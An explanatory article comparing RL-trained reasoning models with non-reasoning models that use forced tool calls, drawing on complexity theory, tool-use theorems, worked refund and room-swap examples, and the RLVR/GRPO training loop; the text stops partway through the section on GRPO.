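# Do reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning differ in kind from non-reasoning models that call tools?

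## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write extended intermediate reasoning before its answer. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, brought reasoning models into wide use. A non-reasoning model has not been trained to reason this way and normally begins its answer immediately. It can still call tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or an order database, and a developer can give it a tool that only keeps a note. If a program forces the model to write such a note before answering, is the resulting system doing less of what a reasoning model does, or something different in kind?

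Product lines once made reasoning and non-reasoning models look clearly separate. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of o3 and GPT-4.1, presents reasoning models as "the planners" and the other GPT models as "the workhorses". In one of its examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gather the order details and the return policy for a returned item, and o3-mini then decides whether the return is valid. A refund claim is a convenient case for comparing systems because deciding it means applying a few written rules to a few facts and answering yes or no.

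### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation through all the network's layers is called a forward pass. A program then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and starts the next pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed throughout. The number of layers is also fixed, so every pass has the same depth, however difficult the next token is to determine. Any information carried from one pass to the next depends only on the tokens so far.

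Those tokens are the model's context. They include the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, the descriptions of the available tools and everything the model has already written. The context window is the maximum length of the context, which is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model.

A model that answers directly draws its answer y from the distribution p(y | x), where x is the context. A model that first writes some intermediate text r draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r), so the overall probability of an answer is the sum Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r) over all possible texts r. The same weights can favour quite different answers depending on whether the model writes r first. This intermediate text is usually called a chain of thought, whether the model was prompted or trained to write it.

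Native reasoning is the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes in a channel its developer reserves for it, with markers that separate it from the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, a model that answers in a single pass has no chance to do scratch work, check itself or change approach halfway. With thinking on, Claude restates the request, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the approaches that fail. The reasoning is still ordinary generated text. OpenAI notes in its guide to reasoning models that reasoning tokens occupy the context window and cost the same as output tokens, and that a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Outsiders rarely get to read the reasoning. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, along with an encrypted copy of the original that the application can send back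 with later requests.

Training shapes this text, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an output is correct. *K2-Think* (2025), the report on a reasoning system of that name, describes a typical recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, optimising directly for correctness instead of for human preferences. A reward for correct results does not specify which intermediate text should lead to them, so the model learns this by trial and error.

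### How a tool call works

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes tool calling in five steps. An application sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model generates structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Generation then stops, and the application's own code runs the function. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application sends a second request containing the original material, the call and its output, and the model generates either an answer or another call. The network processes both the call and the output as tokens in its context, but it generated only the tokens in the call.

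In the notation above, the model draws a call c from p(c | x), the outside program returns a result o from q(o | c), and the model draws its answer from p(y | x, c, o). The result is informative when the tool is an order database, but q is trivial for a scratchpad tool, which returns a word such as "saved" whatever the note contains. Apart from the tool-call wrapping, the scratchpad formula has the same shape as the one for a chain of thought, with c in place of r. The argument that a forced tool call approximates deliberation rests on this likeness, which is fair but leaves out that p(r | x) and p(c | x) may come from differently trained weights.

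By default, the model's output determines whether a tool call happens, but a developer can require some call or one particular call. *Choosing a model* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the service then writes the opening of the call into the model's message, so the model produces no chain of thought before the call, even if the prompt asks for one. Any reasoning has to fit inside the call's arguments, and the schema determines how much fits. OpenAI's tools can accept an arbitrary string or restrict an argument to a fixed list of labels. The term "forced tool call" therefore covers both a call with a free-text argument, which leaves room for a page of reasoning, and a call whose only argument is "allow" or "deny", which leaves room for a single word.

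### One refund claim in four systems

A shop's refund policy has three clauses. Customers may return goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery. The shop does not refund opened earphones. Neither limit applies to a faulty item if the customer reports the fault within 14 days of noticing it. A customer writes that a pair of earphones arrived 41 days ago and has been in use since, and that the left one went silent nine days ago. The right decision is to allow the refund, although the first two clauses alone would rule it out.

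Policy and claim are in the context of all four systems. The table shows what each one adds before the answer.

| System | What enters the context before the answer | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Native reasoning | "41 days, so past the 30-day limit. Opened, so excluded. That means deny. Wait, the left side failed nine days ago, and the fault clause gives 14. Both limits fall away." | Nothing |
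| Forced scratchpad call | The tool's name, then a note: "Late and opened. Fault clause: noticed nine days ago, limit 14, so it applies." Then the reply "saved" | A reply with no information |
| Classifier call | The tool's name, then an argument: "Earphones, 41 days, opened, left side silent." Then the label "deny" | One label |

When the model answers directly, its first word is the decision. The passes that lead up to that word must compare 41 with 30, register the exclusion, find the exception and compare nine with 14, with no written intermediate results to build on. Any explanation that follows comes too late to affect the first word, although the model can still take it back.

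In native reasoning, the model writes each comparison into the context, where every later forward pass can use it. The sample text also contains a mistake and its correction. The model itself set the length of the passage by generating the marker that closes the reasoning channel.

The scratchpad note could contain the same sentences, but a program determined that there would be a note, and the model may not have been trained to use one. Anthropic built such a tool for Claude, the "think" tool, and called the resulting reasoning less comprehensive than native reasoning.

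A classifier is a model that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels. Here it is a separate model that receives only what the call includes, and the call left out the nine days. The main model gets back "deny" without any reasons it could check, and it can repeat or overrule the label.

### Four factors that the everyday contrast runs together

Comparing a reasoning model with a model that calls tools combines at least four differences, each of which can vary without the others: how the developer trained the weights, which channel the text goes into, how many tokens the system uses, and whether anything arrives from outside the model.

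A typical comparison changes several factors at once. A reasoning model might write 20,000 tokens in a channel it practised using during training, while a non-reasoning model writes 60 words into a tool it has never used. If the reasoning model decides more refund claims correctly, the result does not show whether training, familiarity with the channel or the length of the text was responsible. If the non-reasoning model can look up the delivery date in the shop's records, it may do better simply because it had a fact that the other model lacked.

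Switching native reasoning on and off within one model is a cleaner comparison for some purposes, because the weights stay the same. According to Anthropic, the thinking setting and the effort level become part of the prompt, so the two conditions are the same network with different text in front of it. This comparison measures how much writing out the reasoning helps a model that has learned to write it. It provides no evidence about models that never had the training, because a reasoning model still has that training when its reasoning is switched off, and its outputs sometimes show it. In *Troubleshooting thinking*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, occasionally puts internal thinking tags into its visible text, and that instructions not to think make this more common.

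The effect of the channel is hard to separate from the effect of training, because models are trained to use particular channels. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as a command line and a text editor, that Claude has been trained to use on thousands of successful runs. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A home-made scratchpad is a custom tool, so it may do worse than native reasoning only because the model wasn't trained to use it.

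### Four tests of a difference in kind

"Kind" and "degree" have no agreed technical meaning for language models, so two people can accept the same experiments and still disagree because they apply different standards. Four standards are common enough to state as tests, and a claim about kind should name the one it relies on.

Under the computability test, two systems with fixed network designs differ in kind if one can solve a family of problems at every size while the other fails beyond some size, whatever its weights. This is a difference in kind in the strictest sense, because no further training would close the gap. A natural candidate is a refund policy whose exceptions have their own exceptions, chained to any length, since a single pass has a fixed number of layers in which to follow the chain. The test separates systems by how many steps they may take, so it does not obviously separate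 native reasoning from a scratchpad with room for an equally long note.

The test of reach compares a trained model with its base model, which is the same model before the training step in question. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Training that lifts its success rate to 90% makes a solution that was already within reach dependable, which is a change of degree. Producing a solution that the base model never would is a difference in kind. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because at a success rate of one in a million, it takes nearly 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one correct answer. The refund claim has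 only two possible verdicts, so blind guessing soon reaches the right one. The test therefore needs tasks where guessing fails, or graders who mark the grounds as well as the verdict.

Two systems can produce identical text through different internal computations, and the test of mechanism compares those computations. Evidence that reinforcement learning had built components for checking and backtracking that the base model has no version of would favour a difference in kind. If both models used the same components, and the trained model only triggered them more often or at better moments, the difference would more naturally be called one of degree.

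The last test, transfer, gives both systems equal tokens and equal tools on tasks unlike any that earned a reward in training. An advantage that appears only in mathematics and code looks like the result of practice, but one that persists on unfamiliar insurance rules, for example, and that a longer note or a better prompt does not remove, is better evidence of a general capacity that the other system lacks. This is the loosest of the four standards, since "unlike" is a matter of degree, but it is probably the one that matters most to somebody choosing a system to handle refunds.

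The tests can give different results, because two systems that could compute the same things in principle may still differ in reach, mechanism and transfer.

### A functional definition of deliberation

Whether a forced call approximates deliberation depends on what deliberation means. The question is testable under a functional definition, in which deliberation is producing intermediate considerations that change later steps, with the ability to revise them and decide when to stop. Anthropic's account of thinking, which includes checking and abandoning approaches, comes close to this definition.

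By this definition, the direct answer shows no deliberation in its text, though something like it might occur inside a pass. Native reasoning qualifies if the written considerations actually change the answer, an empirical condition that some reasoning text may not meet. The forced note partly qualifies because it contains considerations that the model can revise while the note is open, but a program requires the note and often limits the model to one. The classifier call returns only a label to the main model.

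Some philosophers would reject this definition of deliberation. They hold that deliberating means taking something as a reason and deciding what to do in light of it, which only an agent with aims of its own can do. On that view, none of the four systems deliberates, however well it handles refunds. Another objection is that the definition counts a process as deliberation because of its form, though text that reads like weighing may affect the answer in ways that have little to do with what it states. Both objections concern the word "deliberation" and leave the comparison between systems unaffected. Anyone who accepts them can read the word as "revisable intermediate computation" without changing the argument.

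### How blurred the line is in late 2026

Few current products fit the old division into planners and workhorses. Many are hybrids, in which a single set of weights can run with reasoning on or off, and others don't let developers turn reasoning off. The table gives a partial summary for models available through an API. It draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, including OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and for Google on the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, a guide to how the institute's testing software handles each company's settings.

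| Developer | Reasoning can be off | Reasoning always available to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5; Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 up to "high" effort | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |

According to the institute's guide, users cannot turn off reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. DeepSeek's V4 Pro reasons unless told not to, and Mistral Medium 3.5 reasons only on request.

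Whether users can turn reasoning off is partly a product decision. In the Claude apps, Anthropic does not let users turn thinking off for Opus 5 or Haiku 5.5, although developers can do so through the API. Even when thinking is always on, a model may answer some prompts without reasoning first. In Anthropic's older mode, which *Extended thinking* documents, the model had a budget of at least 1,024 tokens and reasoned on every request. Newer Claude models use an adaptive mode, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that they can reason on some turns of a conversation and not on others. The UK AI Security Institute similarly observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may spend no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at a high effort setting. A model may also reason when the prompt asks it not to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a prompt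 line asking for an answer without deliberation usually worked on Fable 5.1 but does not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an unusual setting called "between_tools", which turns off reasoning before the response and leaves only short progress notes between tool calls. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching, not as reasoning, but they arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning, and the institute's software records them as reasoning. Under the functional definition, the label doesn't matter. A note such as "the fault clause applies, checking the report date next" is a consideration, and if it changes what the model does next, it functions partly as deliberation.

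A fair test would combine native reasoning with a forced tool call, but interfaces also restrict this combination. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject every request that forces a tool call. Other recent Claude models, including Opus 5, accept such requests, but the response then starts with the call and contains no reasoning before it. Forcing a call to a scratchpad tool on these models therefore replaces native reasoning at that point instead of adding to it. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions only with reasoning set to "none". The newer Responses interface allows both, so the limit comes from the interface, not the weights. One outside platform, Narrative, refuses any request that asks for both thinking and a forced call. It says in *Thinking With Forced Tool Choice* that some models would otherwise stop reasoning without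 notice and return "measurably worse answers", but it publishes no measurements.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach tool calls, so its use does not separate the two kinds of model either. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.0 Flash with rewards for tool sequences that were fast and factually accurate, and that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that it could operate a screen, run commands and edit files. This is a second-hand account of closed models and deserves some caution. If it is right, a model that counts as non-reasoning, because it was not trained to write extended reasoning before its answer, can still have gained its skill with tools through reinforcement learning. It would differ from a reasoning model in which behaviour was rewarded.

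## What extra computation do reasoning tokens and tools provide?

Even with perfectly chosen weights, a model that answers directly could not solve some problems. Complexity theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much written text or outside help would make those problems solvable. In this pure form, which sets training aside, the computability test gives a clear result for scratchpad tools, but only about what a model could do with suitable weights.

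### Why one forward pass has a limited number of steps

A forward pass processes all the tokens in the context in parallel, but it runs its layers one after another. A result first computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass. The model must therefore write tokens to carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers of a single pass allow.

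*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the number of sequential steps from input to output in Google's Gemma 3 models. It breaks each network into elementary operations with at most two inputs and counts those along the longest path. For the 27-billion-parameter model with T tokens of context, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, or 11,662 at the maximum context length. For the one-billion-parameter model, it is 4,490. Each step is something like a single multiplication, which is much smaller than a step of reasoning. The minimum number of steps may be lower, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. The important result is that the bounds grow slowly, with each doubling of the context adding only 20 steps for the larger model.

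To make claims about inputs of any length, theorists compare networks with circuits, in which simple gates pass bits forward along wires. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates when their depth stays fixed as the input grows. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems, such as counting votes, that a very large team working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds.

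A transformer that answers directly can only compute functions in the circuit class TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and stack these circuits. The full circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. The result assumes that the network stores its numbers with about log n bits for an input of n tokens. With a constant number of bits, the network can only compute functions in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates.

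The standard example of a problem thought to be beyond TC⁰ is tracking five objects as they change places. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, and each change of places is a permutation, so the task is to compose a long list of permutations. A shortcut of fixed depth exists for four or fewer objects. Nobody has found one for five, and one exists only if TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Claims that a direct answer "cannot" do something usually rest on such conjectures.

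### How the length of the chain of thought matters

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape. The transformer generates t(n) tokens between an input of length n and its answer. Some transformer can do with t(n) tokens whatever a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t(n)² + n² steps. The table combines these bounds with later results from the survey.

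| Tokens before the answer | Problems within reach | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | About log n bits of precision |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | About log n bits of precision |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can decide, including the five objects; nothing that needs much more than n² steps | Also idealised attention and a modified normalisation step |
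| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | As in the row above |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Context and precision that keep growing |

A chain of about log n tokens adds little because the number of possible chains of that length is only polynomial in n, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that the network would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal first proved a looser limit for this case, and their 2025 paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, gives the tighter one.

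A chain of reasoning tokens that grows in proportion to the input is enough to track the five objects, because the model can write down their arrangement after every change. It can then find each new arrangement from the previous one and the next change, using a table lookup of fixed depth. The difficulty comes only from the number of steps that depend on one another.

The assumptions in the third column are mostly mild. Log precision grows slowly; the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The constructions for linear and polynomial chains also assume attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching tokens, a mask that hides the current token, and normalisation that can be applied to part of a layer's input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead holds the precision constant and lets the width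 of the network's internal vectors grow with log n. It proves that, under these assumptions, T tokens of chain of thought suffice for any problem that circuits with T gates can solve.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that the proofs behind the last row let the context window or the precision grow with the input, so they describe a family of ever larger models instead of one model. A product's context window has a fixed size. They show that if a program replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, the system has only a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do ordinary arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, with or without a chain of thought. In practice, then, reasoning tokens allow a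 long but finite computation.

### Why a scratchpad call adds the same computation

These theorems concern the number of tokens that the network generates and can read again, not whether the tokens are in a reasoning channel. This makes it easy to compare native reasoning with a scratchpad tool.

Let f be the function that maps the tokens so far to the next token. In a chain of thought r₁, r₂, …, the model computes the i-th token as f(x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where x is the original context. A forced scratchpad call starts with a few fixed tokens w, which give the tool's name and open its argument, so the model computes the i-th token of its note as f(x, w, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁). The only difference is w, which is the same every time, so with suitable weights it doesn't affect the next token. Any method that works in a chain of thought of T tokens therefore also works in a note of T tokens.

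The reverse is just as simple. A model with a chain of thought can write the wrapping and the word "saved" itself, because both are predictable. If they take c tokens, and CoT(T) and Scratchpad(T) stand for the problems that each system can solve with T tokens of free text, then

CoT(T) ⊆ Scratchpad(T) ⊆ CoT(T + c).

Since c is a constant, it does not affect any row of the table. A scratchpad call with a free-text argument adds the same kind of computation as a chain of thought of equal length. The pause while the application saves the note does not change this, because the internal values at each token in a transformer depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the application sends the conversation back, the network recomputes the values it had while writing, apart from rounding.

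This argument holds only if the tool's schema allows text long enough for the problem and the note stays in the context afterwards. A parameter that accepts only "allow" or "deny" puts the system back in the first row, as does a 60-word limit, although 60 words may be plenty for one refund claim. If the application saves the note elsewhere and removes it from the conversation, the model gains nothing from having written it.

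Under the computability test, native reasoning and a scratchpad belong in the same category, and a direct answer belongs in a different one. The case for forced tool calls likens two formulas, and that comparison holds as a claim about what some set of weights could do.

### Labels, documents and programs

Other tools return something the model did not write. If a tool can return only K different replies, each reply carries at most log₂ K bits of information, so a reply of "allow" or "deny" carries at most one bit. A database lookup can return much more, such as a delivery date or a whole policy, and may supply a fact that appears nowhere in the context. A Python interpreter can run millions of exact steps and return a single number.

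One bit could report the outcome of a year-long calculation, so the number of bits in a label doesn't measure how hard it was to produce. The label's value depends on what the classifier computed and what it had access to. If the classifier is a transformer that answers in one pass, adding it to another model's direct answer makes a deeper system, but its depth is still fixed, so it remains in TC⁰. The combined system may well be more accurate, since the classifier's training data may include thousands of refund claims.

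*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows which tools let recurrent models compute more. These models read the input once and keep a summary of fixed size, so they have finitely many internal states. If the tool also has finitely many states and updates them by fixed rules, a slightly larger model can track the combined states of model and tool without calling anything. The larger model needs at most log₂ |M| extra bits, rounded up, plus a constant, where |M| is the number of states of the tool. A single unlimited tape with commands to read, write and move makes the system Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Without a tape, a model needs at least 2ⁿ states to check whether two strings of n bits are equal.

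This result does not rule out scratchpads helping a transformer. A transformer rereads its context at every step, so a note becomes extra working memory, whereas a recurrent model with a fixed summary would not benefit in this way. The result also assumes that the tool uses finite rules to read the input and answer calls. Zubić and colleagues note that without this condition, a tool with one bit of memory could contain the answer to an arbitrarily hard problem.

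Turing completeness is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Cui and colleagues observe that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of its transformer. The interpreter is already Turing-complete, and the model contributes by writing the right program.

### Two theorems about models with interpreters

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue formally that tools extend what a language model can do. They prove two theorems, one about missing information and the other about length.

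Lin and Xu's first theorem concerns a model's support, the set of texts it generates with nonzero probability. They also define a thresholded version, which includes only texts with probability at least some ε. They claim that for some problems and some ε, the tool-using model's set strictly contains that of a text-only model. The tool-using model can produce anything the text-only model can, because it doesn't have to call its tool. To show that it can also produce more, the proof uses a random oracle, which assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. The tool-using model can query the oracle, while the text-only model has to guess the string, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of success. A complete solution with probability p for the tool-using model therefore has probability p · 2⁻ᵐ for the text-only model. For large enough m, some ε lies between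 these probabilities, so only the tool-using model's set includes the solution.

The factor of 2⁻ᵐ is correct, but it has nothing to do with reasoning, because the oracle's output does not follow from anything in the model's context. No chain of thought could find it, and neither could a human expert. The same is true in the earphone shop example. If the parcel might have arrived on any of the last 64 days, a model without access to the delivery records has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the date, which corresponds to m = 6. The database helps because it contains the date. Lin and Xu present the random oracle as an idealisation of real hash functions such as SHA-256, but those have published algorithms that a model could in principle work through in writing. It would then be calculating the output instead of guessing it, so the factor would no longer apply.

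Only the version with a threshold distinguishes a model with the tool from one without it. A standard language model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero, so its support already includes every string of tokens and a tool cannot add any. With m = 256, the correct string is in the support even without the tool, although its probability is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, but a developer can change that setting without adding a tool.

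The first half of the threshold version's proof also has a gap. A model can still reach its text-only solutions by not calling the tool, but if it calls the tool half the time, those solutions become half as likely, and some may fall below ε. A tool-using model can therefore lose solutions as well as gain them. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that a tool can make some correct answers likely when the model would otherwise have almost no chance of guessing them.

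In the second theorem, Lin and Xu set a budget of B tokens for the prompt, the generated text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is feasible if the model gives positive probability to at least one text that carries it out within the budget. To check every whole number up to ten million, a program needs only a short loop of a few dozen tokens, while a written version has to go through the numbers one at a time. As the problem grows, the written version eventually exceeds any fixed budget while the program still fits, so the tool-using model has strictly more feasible strategies.

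This is closer to a real advantage of interpreters, but the theorem is narrower than it sounds. Since every string has positive probability, "feasible" means only "short enough", even though the model might almost never write the program. The theorem also compares strategies rather than problems. A model can add the numbers from 1 to N in one line, without an interpreter, by using the formula N(N + 1)/2, but Lin and Xu's definition counts this as a different strategy from adding them one by one.

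The largest omission is the number of tokens needed to supply the input. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a program solves in a single call to a numerical library. The call is short because it refers to the matrix by name, but the matrix's million entries still have to get into the interpreter. If they are in the prompt, they use up a million-token limit before either system starts work. The number of tokens the program needs stays nearly constant as the problem grows only when the problem has a short description or the interpreter can already access the data. Many searches and simulations meet this condition. For example, a nine-digit number takes a few tokens to write, and a loop up to it can run for almost a billion steps.

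### One thousand swaps, five ways

The five-object problem shows how these computational requirements compare. Five people, A to E, each start in a different room. A list gives 1,000 swaps, each naming two people who exchange rooms, and the question is who is in which room at the end. If each letter and semicolon is one token, a swap such as "A B;" takes three tokens and the list takes 3,000.

A written solution can record the full arrangement after each swap, using five letters and a separator each time, for 6,000 tokens in all. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* describes this format and a variant that records only what changed. The variant needs about five tokens per swap to list two people and their new rooms, so it saves few tokens, and the model must assemble the final arrangement from scattered entries. The table uses the first format, with allowances of 30 tokens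 for the wrapping and reply of a simple call and 100 for a short program with its wrapping and output.

| System | Tokens added before the answer | Total including the list | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 3,000 | Nothing |
| Chain of thought | 6,000 | 9,000 | Nothing |
| Scratchpad call | 6,030 | 9,030 | "Saved" |
| Classifier with 120 labels, list copied into the call | 3,030 | 6,030 | One label, about 6.9 bits |
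| Interpreter, list copied into the program | 3,100 | 6,100 | The final arrangement |
| Interpreter, list already in a file | 100 | 100 | The final arrangement |

The scratchpad uses 30 more tokens than the chain of thought and performs the same computation. The classifier's label can hold the whole answer, which takes only about 6.9 bits (log₂ 120), but the label is only as accurate as the classifier. A classifier that answers in a single pass has to process all 1,000 swaps in a fixed number of layers, as the direct answer does. The main model uses 3,000 forward passes to copy out the list without recording any intermediate results, and with twice as many it could have solved the problem itself. An application can avoid the copying by passing the list straight to the classifier, but then the main model contributes almost nothing.

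The interpreter composes the swaps without error. But when the model has to copy the list, using the interpreter still takes about two-thirds as many tokens as the chain of thought, and both totals grow in proportion to the list. A window of a million tokens has room for about 111,000 swaps with the chain of thought and about 167,000 with the interpreter, which is a difference of degree. The number of tokens stays constant, as Lin and Xu's theorem requires, only in the last row, where the list never passes through the model.

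Copying can also introduce errors. A model that handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 swaps without an error in only 37% of attempts, whether it tracks the rooms itself or copies the list into a program.

Lee (2026) ran almost exactly this comparison on current models (*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*). Each test document listed up to 1,000 room swaps among five people. At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved all five documents by reasoning alone. They used medians of 27,661 and 15,534 reasoning tokens, or about 28 and 16 per swap, well above the six in the table. In another condition, the models only listed the swapped pairs, 50 lines at a time, and a program used a 120-by-120 multiplication table to combine them. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10, partly because it could process the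 chunks in parallel, and its average cost fell by 55%.

GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, also solved every document with this arrangement. Of the ten models that Lee tested without the program, only three solved all five of the longest documents. The comparison is small, with only five documents at each length, and the task suits the program unusually well, since a simple text-matching rule also solved every document when it replaced the language model. Still, the tool clearly made trained reasoning unnecessary in this case.

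Lee's multiplication table is also a finite-state tool, with 120 states. By Zubić and colleagues' accounting, it is therefore equivalent to giving an idealised recurrent model seven more bits, plus a constant. It helped a transformer that answers directly far more than that, because it performed sequential steps that are hard to fit into a single pass.

### What a network can express and what it learns

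Theory does not rule out a correct direct answer in the first row of the table. The limit on direct answers applies to lists of unlimited length, and 1,000 swaps is not very long for a deep network. The network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in about ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a list of n items, which is 45 layers for 1,000 items. Some ordinary open models have 64 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained small networks on a closely related task, with 100 million examples, and fitted a curve that implies about 32 layers at this length. That estimate is an extrapolation, since their deepest network had 24 layers.

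Real models fall far short of this. When Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B to compose just two permutations of five objects, it was right in 3 cases out of 100 without visible reasoning and in 96 when it wrote intermediate steps. No theorem prevents a network from composing two permutations in one pass, but this model's training had not produced weights that did so reliably.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found the same pattern more widely. They compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers, and predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy. An "easy" prediction often relies on weights that a theorist built by hand, which training may never find. For example, their small transformers failed to fit even the training data for parity, the task of deciding whether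 a string contains an odd number of ones, although parity is in TC⁰. The equivalence between scratchpads and chains of thought is also a result about which weights exist, so training may not find those weights either.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three instruction-tuned models with no separate reasoning phase on ordinary benchmarks. The models answered school and competition mathematics problems either within a few dozen tokens or with up to 2,048 tokens for a chain of thought. The chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On competition problems, Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with the fewest steps to 15.4% on those with seven or more, while its chain-of-thought accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. Steps were estimated by a rough count of equations. The chain of thought made little difference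 on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, and it lowered the smallest Qwen model's score on a programming test by 28.7 points.

The steep decline reflects what these networks learned to do in one pass, not the formal bound that motivated the study. That bound applies to these models only at input lengths that could not physically exist, as Kurtulush acknowledges, and the problems involve only a handful of steps. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of written intermediate results from that of extra computation, because the chain of thought provided both.

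For the comparison with reasoning models, the size of the gain matters more than its exact cause. The instruction-tuned models improved enormously when given room to write, without any further training. Instruction tuning had already taught them to work step by step, so the result does not show that models without that training would improve as much. Reinforcement learning might add to this habit or only make it more reliable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the outcome to vary. It finds that rewarding correct final answers can lead a transformer to reason in steps, but only with the right training data.

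## Does reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its base model could not?

Under the test of reach, reasoning models differ in kind if reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable, but not if it only makes existing successes more frequent. Researchers have argued about which it does since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems, where a program can easily check thousands of answers.

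### The training loop

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several complete solutions to the same problem, typically 8 or 16. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct solutions more probable and those in incorrect solutions less probable. The adjusted model writes the next batch of solutions, and the loop repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

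Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each solution against the others in its group. A solution with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the update raises or lowers the log-probability of its tokens in proportion to Aᵢ. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58.

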